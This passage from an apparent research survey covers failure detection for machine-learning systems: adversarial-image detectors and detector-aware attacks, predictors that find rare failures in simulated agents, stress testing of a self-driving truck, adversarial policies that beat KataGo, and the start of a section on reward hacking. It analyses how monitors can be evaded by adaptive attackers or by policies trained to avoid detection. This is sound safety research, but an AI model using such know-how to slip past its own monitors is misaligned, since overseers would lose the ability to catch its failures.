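Metzen and colleagues' training data labels a picture 1 if someone attacked it, even if the classifier still gets it right. Clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong count as negative examples. The classifier was 91.3% accurate on clean test pictures, so a detector that matched these labels perfectly would flag none of the 8.7% it got wrong.

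The labels also don't determine how the detector responds to harmless noise. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) pointed out soon afterwards that this response was unknown for Metzen and colleagues' detector.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a density model, which estimates how probable a picture is, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The model assigns a probability to each pixel value given the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole picture. They converted this to bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one pixel value, which is higher for less probable pictures. Clean test pictures average about 3.0 bits per dimension.

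They then randomly changed every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%, but 9,874 of the 10,000 noisy pictures needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the 10,000 clean ones.

A threshold of 4.5 bits therefore detects noise very well, catching 98.7% of the noisy pictures at a false-positive rate of 1.75%. But it is almost useless for detecting failures. It flags at least 8,604 of the 8,730 noisy pictures that the classifier got right, so its false-positive rate for wrong answers among noisy pictures is at least 98.6%. A network trained to separate noisy pictures from clean ones could score just as well by learning what noise looks like, without learning anything about which pictures the classifier gets wrong.

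Whether noise does harm also depends on the classifier. Song and colleagues describe a modified version of their classifier that answers at random whenever a picture needs 4.5 bits or more. By their calculation, it would be 90.6% accurate on clean pictures and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. Both classifiers receive the same noisy pictures, with the same density scores, so a detector that examines only the picture can't distinguish the classifier that will usually be right from the one that will usually be wrong.

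The density model separated random noise from clean pictures especially well, though noise was not the most harmful change. The model had more trouble with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest change that produces an error.

Detectors that use the classifier's own features can flag far fewer of the noisy pictures that leave the classifier's answer unchanged. Yun and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures and kept only those on which the answer stayed the same. With noise of up to 8/255 and a threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures, their detector flagged 4.5% of the noisy ones. The density model flagged nearly all pictures with noise of that size. The difference is consistent with the fact that most random noise runs parallel to the decision boundary and so has little effect on the features that determine the answer.

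The researchers also compared clean pictures with altered copies, measuring how much the difference between the two grew from one layer of the classifier to the next. Across 12 combinations of classifier and picture collection, 87.5% of attacked copies exceeded the normal limit at some layer, compared with 3.6% of copies with noise, cropping or mirroring. The 3.6% is low partly because the researchers had set the limits using those same three harmless changes, so the evidence that attacks and harmless changes affect the network differently is the 87.5%.

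Heavier changes still cause many false alarms. At the same 5% threshold, Yun and colleagues' detector flagged 17.5% of pictures with noise of up to 32/255, even though the noise had not changed the classifier's answer. In another test, it flagged 35% of pictures with severe Gaussian noise and 79% of heavily pixelated ones. That test did not exclude any pictures that fooled the classifier, so some of those alarms may not have been mistakes. Resetting the threshold with examples of each change brought the rates back to about 5%.

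Such a correction covers only the harmless changes that developers think to include, and it can reduce the share of attacks caught. In a simplified version of the detector, which has the clean original for comparison, a threshold based only on noisy pictures wrongly flagged 66% of cropped ones. A threshold based only on cropped pictures caught 96% of attacks but flagged 22% of noisy pictures. A threshold based on noisy, cropped and mirrored pictures together flagged 4% to 6% of each kind and caught 88% of attacks.

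*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that adding harmless noisy pictures to its detector's training data greatly reduces false alarms on such pictures. The detector remains unsuited to attacks that don't look like noise.

Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?*, come closer to detecting failure itself. For each class, they train a network to reconstruct clean pictures of that class. When the classifier labels a picture "dog", the "dog" network tries to reconstruct it, and the detector flags the picture if the reconstruction is poor. It therefore flags a cat picture that an attack has caused the classifier to label "dog", but not a noisy cat picture that the classifier still labels "cat". In principle, it could also flag a clean cat picture that the classifier mistakes for a dog, because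 it tests whether the picture fits the label. The check depends on how well the reconstruction networks can distinguish the classes.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

In the transfer tests above, the attacks targeted only the classifier. Metzen and colleagues also tried an attack that targeted their detector as well. Its most effective versions reduced the detector's accuracy almost to chance and the classifier's to below 30%. They then retrained the detector on attacks of this kind, and its accuracy stayed above 70% against every version they tried.

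Progress after that was slow. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) reports that its detector caught 49% of detector-aware attacks on ImageNet in the worst case, with a false-positive rate of 20%. Earlier detectors had caught none at the same false-positive rate.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, revived retraining under the name RADAR. They trained six detectors on PGD and retrained them on one detector-aware attack, leaving the classifiers unchanged. The table shows averages over the six detectors. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the ImageNet pictures came from 50 classes. An attack succeeds if it fools both the classifier and the detector, with the detector's false-positive rate set to 5%.

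| Pictures | AUROC on PGD, before and after | AUROC on detector-aware attack, before and after | Success of that attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 99% | 13%, 98% | 84%, 1% |
| SVHN | 100%, 100% | 0%, 99% | 98%, 0% |
| ImageNet | 100%, 98% | 0%, 99% | 98%, 0% |

An AUROC of 0% means that, before retraining, the detectors scored nearly every attacked picture lower than nearly every clean one. All six detectors scored 100% on the ordinary test, PGD on CIFAR-10, but on the detector-aware attack one scored 61%, another 15% and the other four 0%.

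So training on optimized examples helps a great deal. The retrained detectors also had AUROCs of 94% or more against a second detector-aware attack, and most worked about as well when the attack targeted a different classifier. Detectors without such training still do poorly against detector-aware attacks. At a false-positive rate of 5%, 77% to 79% of these attacks succeeded against Yun and colleagues' detector, which was trained only on clean images. Combining it with an adversarially trained classifier reduced that share to under 7%. The detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far published in October 2026 had average AUROCs of 79% and 84% on two image datasets in a detector-aware test, higher than the older methods they tried but well below its scores on ordinary attacks. These studies use different attacks and measures, so their figures can't be used to rank the detectors.

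The improvement from retraining has so far been shown only close to the training examples. The second attack in Lapid and colleagues' tests closely resembles the first, and both make small changes to pixel values under the same limit. They trained with changes of up to 16/255. At other sizes, the attack's success rate rose as high as 17%, and smaller changes were generally harder to detect, as Metzen and colleagues had found seven years earlier. The main tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so they don't show how often the retrained detectors would flag harmless noise.

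Training on one kind of distortion can make a system worse at handling another, as with the adversarially trained network that did worse on noisy digits. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) reports a similar effect between two kinds of attack, again in classifiers rather than detectors. OpenAI trained classifiers against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value, and tested them on attacks with a limit on the sum of all changes. At first, training against stronger attacks made the classifiers more robust to both kinds. Beyond a certain point, robustness to the first kind stayed about the same but robustness to the second declined, which a developer testing only the first kind would have missed.

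OpenAI therefore recommends testing on distortions unlike those in training, such as artificial fog, snow and elastic warping, over a wide range of sizes. Its score for such tests compares a classifier with one trained against the distortion in question, and a score near 100 means that the two do about equally well. Detectors can be compared in the same way. In Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the detector trained on FGSM was 11 points better than guessing on the length version of DeepFool, while the detector trained on that attack was 35 points better. By this measure, FGSM training provided less than a third of the benefit of training on the attack itself.

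## Simulated walking and driving: failures of weak agents and of trained agents

A robot that falls once in 110,000 episodes provides almost no examples of falling, whereas developers can make as many altered pictures as a detector needs. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind therefore trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. The predictor helped them find the trained agent's failures hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing did.

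The experiments used two simulated agents. One drives a car on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body and fails if its head drops below 0.7 meters. Every episode has a starting condition x, which is the shape of the track for the driving agent and the initial pose for the humanoid.

### Learning from weaker agents

Training an agent by trial and error already produces a record of failures. Early versions of the agent fail often, and many training methods cause more failures by adding random noise to the agent's actions so that it tries new things. For each training episode, Uesato and colleagues recorded the start x, whether the agent failed, and a description θ of the agent at that moment. θ contains the stage of training and the amount of added noise, if any.

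They discarded the episodes from early in training, when the agent fails very often. On the remaining episodes (150,000 for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid), they trained a network to output f(x, θ), the probability that version θ of the agent fails from start x.

Uesato and colleagues tested trained agents with a method they call a continuation approach. They drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the usual distribution of starts, scored them all and ran the agent only from the highest-scoring start. They repeated this with fresh draws until the agent failed. Scoring a start takes far less computation than running an episode.

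A simple example explains why it can work. Suppose that

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g(x) measures how difficult a start is and h(θ) measures how prone a version of the agent is to failure. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it produces the failures needed to learn g in a thousandth of the episodes. The final agent's h is hard to learn because that agent almost never fails. But an error in h multiplies every start's score by the same number and leaves their order unchanged, so the search still picks the same start. Only g has to carry over from the weak agents to the final one.

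Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, but the search only requires that the final agent's riskiest starts be among those with the highest scores. The method would not work if the final agent failed mainly from starts that earlier versions had handled well.

### How quickly the predictor found failures

The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median and range over five trained agents. Replay goes through the agent's old training failures, most recent first.

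| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |
| Replay | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) |
| Predictor | 5 (3 to 11) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, random testing needed 77 hours to find a fall, while the predictor needed 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it.

Replay did much worse than the predictor, although both used the same training record. The humanoid that no longer fell from any of its old starts still fell from new ones, and for none of the five humanoids did the predictor need more than 56 episodes. That agent evidently remained weak against similar poses. (In driving, replay had little to work with. The agents had trained on unusually hard tracks. The normal distribution could produce fewer than 20 of these, and none of those few led to a failure.)

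These results also give a rough idea of how well the predictor would work as a monitor. The highest-scoring of 10,000 poses typically lies in the top 0.01% of scores. Falls were about 3,100 times as common there as among normal poses, which means the top 0.01% accounts for about 31% of all falls. When Uesato and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of only 1,000 poses, the median number of episodes needed to find a fall rose to 173, which implies that the top 0.1% of scores accounts for about 64% of falls. For driving, the top 0.1% accounts for about 20% of crashes.

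That is strong performance at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, but a monitor that flagged those humanoid poses would still raise roughly 170 false alarms for every fall.

Choosing the highest of many scores is a form of best-of-n sampling, and it could have favored starts that the predictor scored too high. This did not become a problem over the range that Uesato and colleagues tried. With ten times as many candidates as in the main experiment, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell further, to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid.

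### Estimating how often an agent fails

One failure doesn't tell a developer how often the agent fails. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which tests risky starts more often than they normally occur and gives each failure found there less weight. If p(x) is the normal probability density of start x, they draw starts with density

q(x) = √f(x) · p(x) / Z,

where Z is the average of √f(x) over normal starts. In practice, they draw a normal start, keep it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again without running the agent. A start with a predicted failure probability of 1% passes this filter 10% of the time, and a start with a probability of 0.01% passes 1% of the time.

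Each failure then has weight p(x)/q(x), which equals Z/√f(x). The estimated risk is the sum of these weights divided by the number of episodes. If f is wrong by a constant factor, the estimate is again unaffected, because the factor cancels between Z and √f(x).

The square root appears because the start doesn't fully determine the outcome. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), where f is now the true failure probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this integral is smallest when q is proportional to √f · p. If every start either always failed or never did, f would be 1 or 0, √f would equal f, and the best plan would be to test only the starts that fail.

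Random testing needed 11,000 episodes for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid to have a 95% chance of estimating the risk within a factor of three. Importance sampling needed 750 and 15,000, respectively. These reductions are much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because a risk estimate has to account for all the ways the agent fails.

Such estimates can also help developers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Thirty-six never failed in random testing, even over 500,000 episodes, so those results could not be used to rank them. The version selected using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest.

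Importance sampling can go wrong when the predictor gives a very low score to one type of failure. Tests then rarely include that type, and most estimates come out too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where an existing method missed the third and produced a biased estimate.

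Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covered the failures well, because any failures it neglected would have made the estimates vary wildly. They also checked the estimates against millions of random episodes. But a margin of a factor of three is wide enough to include an estimate that missed half of all failures. They report that importance sampling kept its advantage with narrower margins.

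### Later tests of the same idea

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tried Uesato and colleagues' method on three other simulated agents: one that parks a car, a walking humanoid, and one that drives from camera images. In 100 tests, random starts produced about one failure for each agent. Uesato and colleagues' method found 13 for parking, 1 for the humanoid and 5 for driving. Biagiola and Tonella's most productive search, which repeatedly changed recorded failures to raise their predicted risk, found 27, 4 and 42.

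The gains were bound to be smaller than DeepMind's. No method can make an agent that fails once in 100 random tests fail more than 100 times as often. Biagiola and Tonella also had only 194 to 270 training failures for their predictors, and for the humanoid and the driver, they counted a start as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs. Still, one failure in 100 tests for the humanoid is a weak result, and it shows that having training failures doesn't guarantee a useful predictor.

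They then trained agents in easier environments to help the agents better handle situations where they had previously failed. Replay now did no better than random testing for parking and the humanoid, finding about one failure in 100 tests. Using a predictor trained on how close each episode had come to failure, including the successful ones, they found 3 failures for parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 for driving. Near misses may therefore still help developers find failures in an agent that rarely fails.

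In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what carries over from one version to the next. They used the same three tasks and reran the final agents from starts in the training record. Of 10,658 humanoid starts, 439 that had led to a fall now ended safely, which was more than half of the recorded falls, while 406 that had ended safely now led to a fall.

Some of this turnover must be chance. If a start leads to a fall 30% of the time, a second run will usually end safely even if the agent hasn't changed. The two numbers are nearly equal, which fits this explanation, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes from single runs are noisy. In parking, 71 failures disappeared and only 20 new ones appeared, which looks more like real improvement.

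The turnover barely affected the predictors. A simple network trained on the old humanoid outcomes had an AUROC of 71% on both the old outcomes and the new ones. Xu and colleagues' own predictor, which simulates the whole episode before predicting the outcome, scored 81% on the old outcomes and 80% on the new ones. For driving, it scored 83% on both. As in DeepMind's experiments, the kinds of starting conditions that lead to failure persisted longer than the individual failures.

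A search can find many failures while exploring little of the failure set. When Xu and colleagues combined their predictor with a search that altered old driving failures, 50 tests produced an average of 36.8 failures, but 33 were exact copies of recorded failures. Nearly all of the other 3.8 showed the same behavior.

### Starts outside the training range

Uesato and colleagues' search could choose only among starting conditions that the normal distribution produced, so the humanoid predictor never encountered an unfamiliar kind of pose. The driving predictor was trained almost entirely on tracks outside that distribution, but those tracks had sharper turns, so the search used it on easier tracks than the ones it was trained on.

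Xu and colleagues tested other departures from the training range. For parking, the simple network's AUROC fell from 68% on normal starts to 43% on parking spaces absent from training, which is worse than guessing. It scored 58% when the car started from positions beyond the training range. Their own predictor scored 82% on normal starts, 63% on new spaces and 81% on new positions. Simulating the episode apparently helps when the car starts a little farther away, but much less when the destination is new.

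*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reports a similar limit for drones. Its predictor of how close a drone will come to obstacles raised the share of critical tests from about 10% to 42%, but the predictions transferred less well to missions with different flight paths.

### Agents that do not share a training history

The weak and strong agents in DeepMind's experiments were versions of one agent. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) distinguishes this situation from one with several equally competent systems that behave differently. The paper illustrates both situations with a car that has a blind spot and has to yield to a pedestrian. In the first series of tests, the blind spot always points in the same direction but shrinks from 30° to 6°. In the second, each car's blind spot points in a different direction.

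In the first series, a pedestrian who walks into the middle of the old blind spot will often still be invisible to the improved car, but in the second, a path that causes one car to fail may be harmless with the next. Corso and Kochenderfer train an artificial adversary to control the pedestrian, and report that an adversary taken from an earlier system and trained further often ends up worse than one trained from scratch. Starting from old failures can therefore hinder a search as well as help it.

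Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured how much worse predictors perform when trained on failures of other agents rather than failures of the agent under test. They scored the predictors by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged starts that lead to failure, averaged over different alarm thresholds.

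| Task | Trained on the agent itself | Trained on two other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Catching prey as a group | 0.15 | 0.08 and 0.07 |
| Navigating as a group | 0.67 | 0.12 and 0.31 |
| Walking over rough terrain | 0.21 | 0.18 and 0.12 |

The loss was largest in group navigation, even though the other agents there were versions of the same system. In walking, where the other agents used different learning algorithms, one of the two predictors lost little. This may be because a start in the walking task describes the terrain, and a pit that is hard for one walker is probably hard for another. In group navigation, collisions depend more on how the agents respond to one another.

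Training the weaker navigation predictor further on the agent under test raised its score from 0.12 to 0.59, but this took 150,000 tests. For an agent as reliable as DeepMind's humanoid, that many random tests would produce only one or two failures.

A change of test environment can also weaken the connection. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) used tests that need few resources to predict failures in tests that need more. For a driving planner, the low-resource test replayed recorded traffic, and the high-resource test let the simulation respond to the planner. In the regions where failures occurred, the low-resource scores had an average correlation of only about 0.15 with a model's predictions of the high-resource scores. For a vision system tested on real streets and on a synthetic copy of them, the correlation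 was about 0.5, and the low-resource tests were more helpful.

### Searching over disturbances

Unlike the methods so far, which choose how an episode starts, adaptive stress testing controls what happens during the episode. It trains an adversary to add disturbances, such as sensor noise, and rewards the adversary for causing a failure with the most probable disturbances it can find. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to look for the most likely near-collisions between aircraft equipped with prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system.

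Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the adversary adds noise to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At each step the adversary receives the logarithm of the noise's probability, so improbable noise costs more. If the episode ends without a collision, it also pays a penalty of

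α + c · (smallest distance to the other vehicle),

where α and c are constants that the testers choose.

In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never crashed. After training, the adversary caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based sampling starts with random noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the noise in those nine runs was about as probable as ordinary random noise.

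The adversary's noise was far less probable than the diffusion method's, with an average log-probability of −2,870 against −1,491. These sums cover episodes of different lengths, so the comparison is not exact, but a difference of only 10 would make a sequence about 22,000 times less probable. The adversary also tended to repeat a single pattern of failure, while the diffusion method found more varied ones.

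The choice of α affects how closely the failures resemble random ones. Warner and colleagues report that a small penalty made the adversary's noise more probable but caused fewer collisions. A tester who increases the pressure to find failures may thus find more of them, but normal sensor noise is less likely to produce those failures.

The search can also add features to a failure that are unrelated to the truck's weakness. A collision required noise that shifted the other vehicle to the left, but the adversary also added an unnecessary shift to the right just before impact. A monitor trained on these runs might learn to look for the shift to the right and miss collisions without it.

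Warner and colleagues found that the trained adversary also caused a collision in all 200 runs with a slightly different cut-in distance. This shows that one search result can apply to similar situations. It doesn't show that random failures predict searched ones, since random testing found no failures to compare. A simpler driving model crashed in 40% of random tests, but the study doesn't use those crashes to predict the truck's. Doing so would have been closer to DeepMind's experiment.

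### When training works against the predictor

In DeepMind's experiments, training penalized every crash and fall. The trained agents' failures were mostly those that training had not eliminated, so they plausibly resembled earlier failures. In reward hacking, by contrast, training makes the failure more common, and the final policy may depend on a trick that weak versions never discovered. The weak versions' failures would then contain no examples of that trick.

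Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the tested agent's failures "look nothing like the failure modes observed in the related agents". Their experiments do not show how a developer could tell this in advance.

The experiments also didn't train any agent to fail where the predictor expected success. They came closest when Uesato and colleagues chose which humanoids to test. They used the version of each agent that had done best in the predictor-guided risk estimates, and the predictor still found falls quickly. But choosing among existing versions applies much less pressure than training does, and less than researchers have applied by training opponents specifically to beat Go programs.

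Stronger pressure could arise if developers used the predictor to improve the agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest adding the failures it finds to the training data. Suppose this stopped all of the humanoid's falls from the 0.1% of poses with the highest scores and changed nothing else. About 36% of its falls would remain. A search that ran only the highest-scoring of 10,000 poses would then find almost no falls, although the humanoid would still fall about once in 300,000 episodes.

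## Go programs: losses to opponents trained to beat them

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, a free Go program, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, began a three-game match against it with a head start of two stones. He lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Yet KataGo loses most of its games against certain opponents that play at a beginner's level. Researchers call these opponents adversarial policies, because they are trained to make one particular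 program fail.

### Self-play with added noise

KataGo's neural network estimates how promising each possible move is and who will win. Before every move, KataGo uses these estimates to search ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the search examines. KataGo learns by playing against itself and training its network to predict the moves the search favored and the result of the game.

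A program that always played its favorite moves would see little else. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu, who created KataGo, describes how it adds noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search:

P(c) = 0.75 · P_raw(c) + 0.25 · η(c).

Here P_raw(c) is the network's probability for move c, and η is a set of random weights concentrated on a few legal moves. These weights make the search try some moves it would otherwise skip. Most of those moves are bad, so KataGo discounts the extra search they received when it trains the network on the results.

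Self-play therefore resembles a vast random test of positions near KataGo's own style of play, although both sides try to win and can learn to punish mistakes. But the noise affects one decision at a time, and the search soon drops a move that doesn't help. If a winning plan needs 20 moves that look bad, and noise gives KataGo a 10% chance of playing each one, the whole plan would occur about once in 10²⁰ attempts, whereas the version of KataGo that researchers attacked in 2022 had learned from about 57 million games.

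### Training an opponent against a fixed program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a much smaller network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which steered it toward positions that KataGo would handle badly. They could query KataGo's network but did not use its internal weights. An untrained network would lose every game against the full program, so they started with weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the new network improved.

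Their first opponent exploited the way games end. A game of Go is over when both players pass in succession, and the opponent led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

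The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and got an opponent that wins by capturing large ring-shaped groups. Training this cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits per move. Even at 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

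The cyclic adversary plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### The weakness with ring-shaped groups

The cyclic adversary first sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, this took more than 100 moves, and for most of that time KataGo could easily have saved the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

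Wu suspects that the network passes information from point to point around the ring without detecting when that information has returned to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the ring as safe. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was closed in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the real state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This confirms that the closed ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties more than once.

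More search corrected some of KataGo's losing moves but not all of them. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

### Opponents that play randomly or by a simple rule

Wang and colleagues also tested four opponents that follow fixed rules. One plays random legal moves, one plays random moves as near the edge as possible, one fills the board in a spiral, and one mirrors KataGo's last move. The edge player won 45% of games against KataGo without search when KataGo played black. An older version of KataGo, also without search, lost every game to both the random player and the edge player.

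KataGo became much harder for these opponents to beat when it searched with just four visits per move. The rule against early passing also stopped nearly all of their wins, even when KataGo did not search. Random play therefore probably found the passing failure, the same one that the trained opponent found first. Training an opponent to find the cyclic failure took about 110 times as much computation, and there is no evidence that the simple opponents ever produced that failure. The simple opponents even had a slight advantage in this test, because the researchers had based them on the trained opponent's behavior.

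### Known attacks and new ones

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. Five months later, the original cyclic adversary won none of 400 games against the updated program at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

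*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's continued training on such positions. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against the program and training the program against that attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

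The table shows how often the attackers won, with the program's visits per move in parentheses. The researchers made most of the new attackers by training earlier ones further against the defended program.

| Program | Known attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| After nine rounds | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) |
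| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from two attackers that beat the December version. One attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's fell from 91% to zero. The new attacker needed extra training that took only 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network.

This new attacker, which builds an unusually large ring, could also beat the December version. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of their games, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that version. The December version was therefore already vulnerable to the large ring, but the earlier attacker's training had produced a different one.

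A patch can also create a failure. In some positions, whoever moves next in one corner loses stones there, so both players should pass. The patch against early passing forced KataGo to move in such positions, and Wang and colleagues found another trained opponent that won by exploiting this. That opponent lost to the unpatched program.

The nine-round defense provided some protection. Each new version of the program soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and it remained strong against earlier attackers. Two other attackers, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games against the final version at 512 visits, but 4% and 5% at 4,096. The final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

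Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenses, which limited how many attacks the program could learn from. Tseng and colleagues recommend developing ways to find varied attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one method, MADRID, which looks for situations an agent handles badly and doesn't train an opponent to find them.

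The original attack, which had been trained against KataGo, rarely beat the vision transformer at 512 visits, even though the transformer had no training on ring positions. A developer who tried only that attack would have concluded that the new architecture had nearly solved the problem, but it was still vulnerable to a retrained attack.

The attacker that won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits did so without rings, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating a board position prevented it. Wu examined older versions of KataGo and found that they misjudged these positions too.

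More recent work outside Go found a similar pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a decoder, a program that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the decoder reduced a learned attack's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a weakness at a different point in the decoder's input.

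### What this implies for monitors

Neither Go study trained a separate monitor, but a network that forecasts the result of a game does a similar job. In the passing games, KataGo's forecast of the final score shortly before the end was off by about 223 points, while the forecast from the attacker's much smaller network was off by less than 2. The attacker had trained on games that contained this failure and KataGo had not, so this is evidence that a monitor can learn to recognize a failure once a search has found examples to train on.

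Failures caused by new attacks are harder to recognize. A developer who tested the May 2024 version on the two stored attacks would have expected it to lose at most 3% of games, but an attack found by a new search won 75%. A monitor trained on a fixed collection of attacks could likewise do well on that collection and miss a new variant.

The comparison with monitors is imperfect because a monitor only has to notice danger, which may be easier than finding a good Go move. The new attackers also queried the defended network throughout training, which ordinary opponents don't do, so 75% is not KataGo's failure rate in normal use. The result is most relevant to monitors that face an adaptive attacker or a policy whose training rewards it for avoiding detection.

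Records from weaker versions would probably have helped less with Go programs than with DeepMind's humanoid, which fell less often as it improved. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer became more vulnerable to cyclic attacks as it grew stronger. Similarly, the attack that beat the 2022 version of KataGo did not transfer well to a very early version. Wang and colleagues think the early version made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its groups. Its games would have contained few good examples of this failure, though they would have contained others.

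### A weakness that people can understand and use

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, studied the cyclic adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, so the attack does not depend on exact sequences of moves that mean nothing to a person. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program then available on a public server. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, while Shin had needed a two-stone head start for his win in ordinary play.

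Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat several other Go programs. Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best programs, even with a nine-stone handicap, by deliberately playing as if they were clueless. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him describing confusing moves that the program follows until its position collapses. He did not mention ring-shaped groups, but his account is broadly consistent with the cyclic attack.

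Some attacks are easier to copy than others. Pelrine reproduced the large-ring attack on his third attempt, against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another cyclic attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He reproduced the two-stone attack only when KataGo played without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits.

People see the cyclic attacks as variations on one idea and can defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. KataGo's network learned to handle particular rings without learning this general rule. A hand-written check for surrounded rings might therefore catch variants that a monitor trained on examples would miss. KataGo already uses hand-written checks for some other patterns that its network struggles to judge. A check for rings would not help against the two-stone attack, however, and whoever wrote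 it would first have to know that rings were a problem, which Wang and colleagues learned only through their search.

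## Traffic and epidemic control: detecting policies that exploit their reward

KataGo lost because researchers trained opponents against it, but an agent can also fail without an opponent when its own training rewards the wrong thing. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards to see when this happens. It then tested whether a monitor could detect the bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one.

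### Nine flawed rewards

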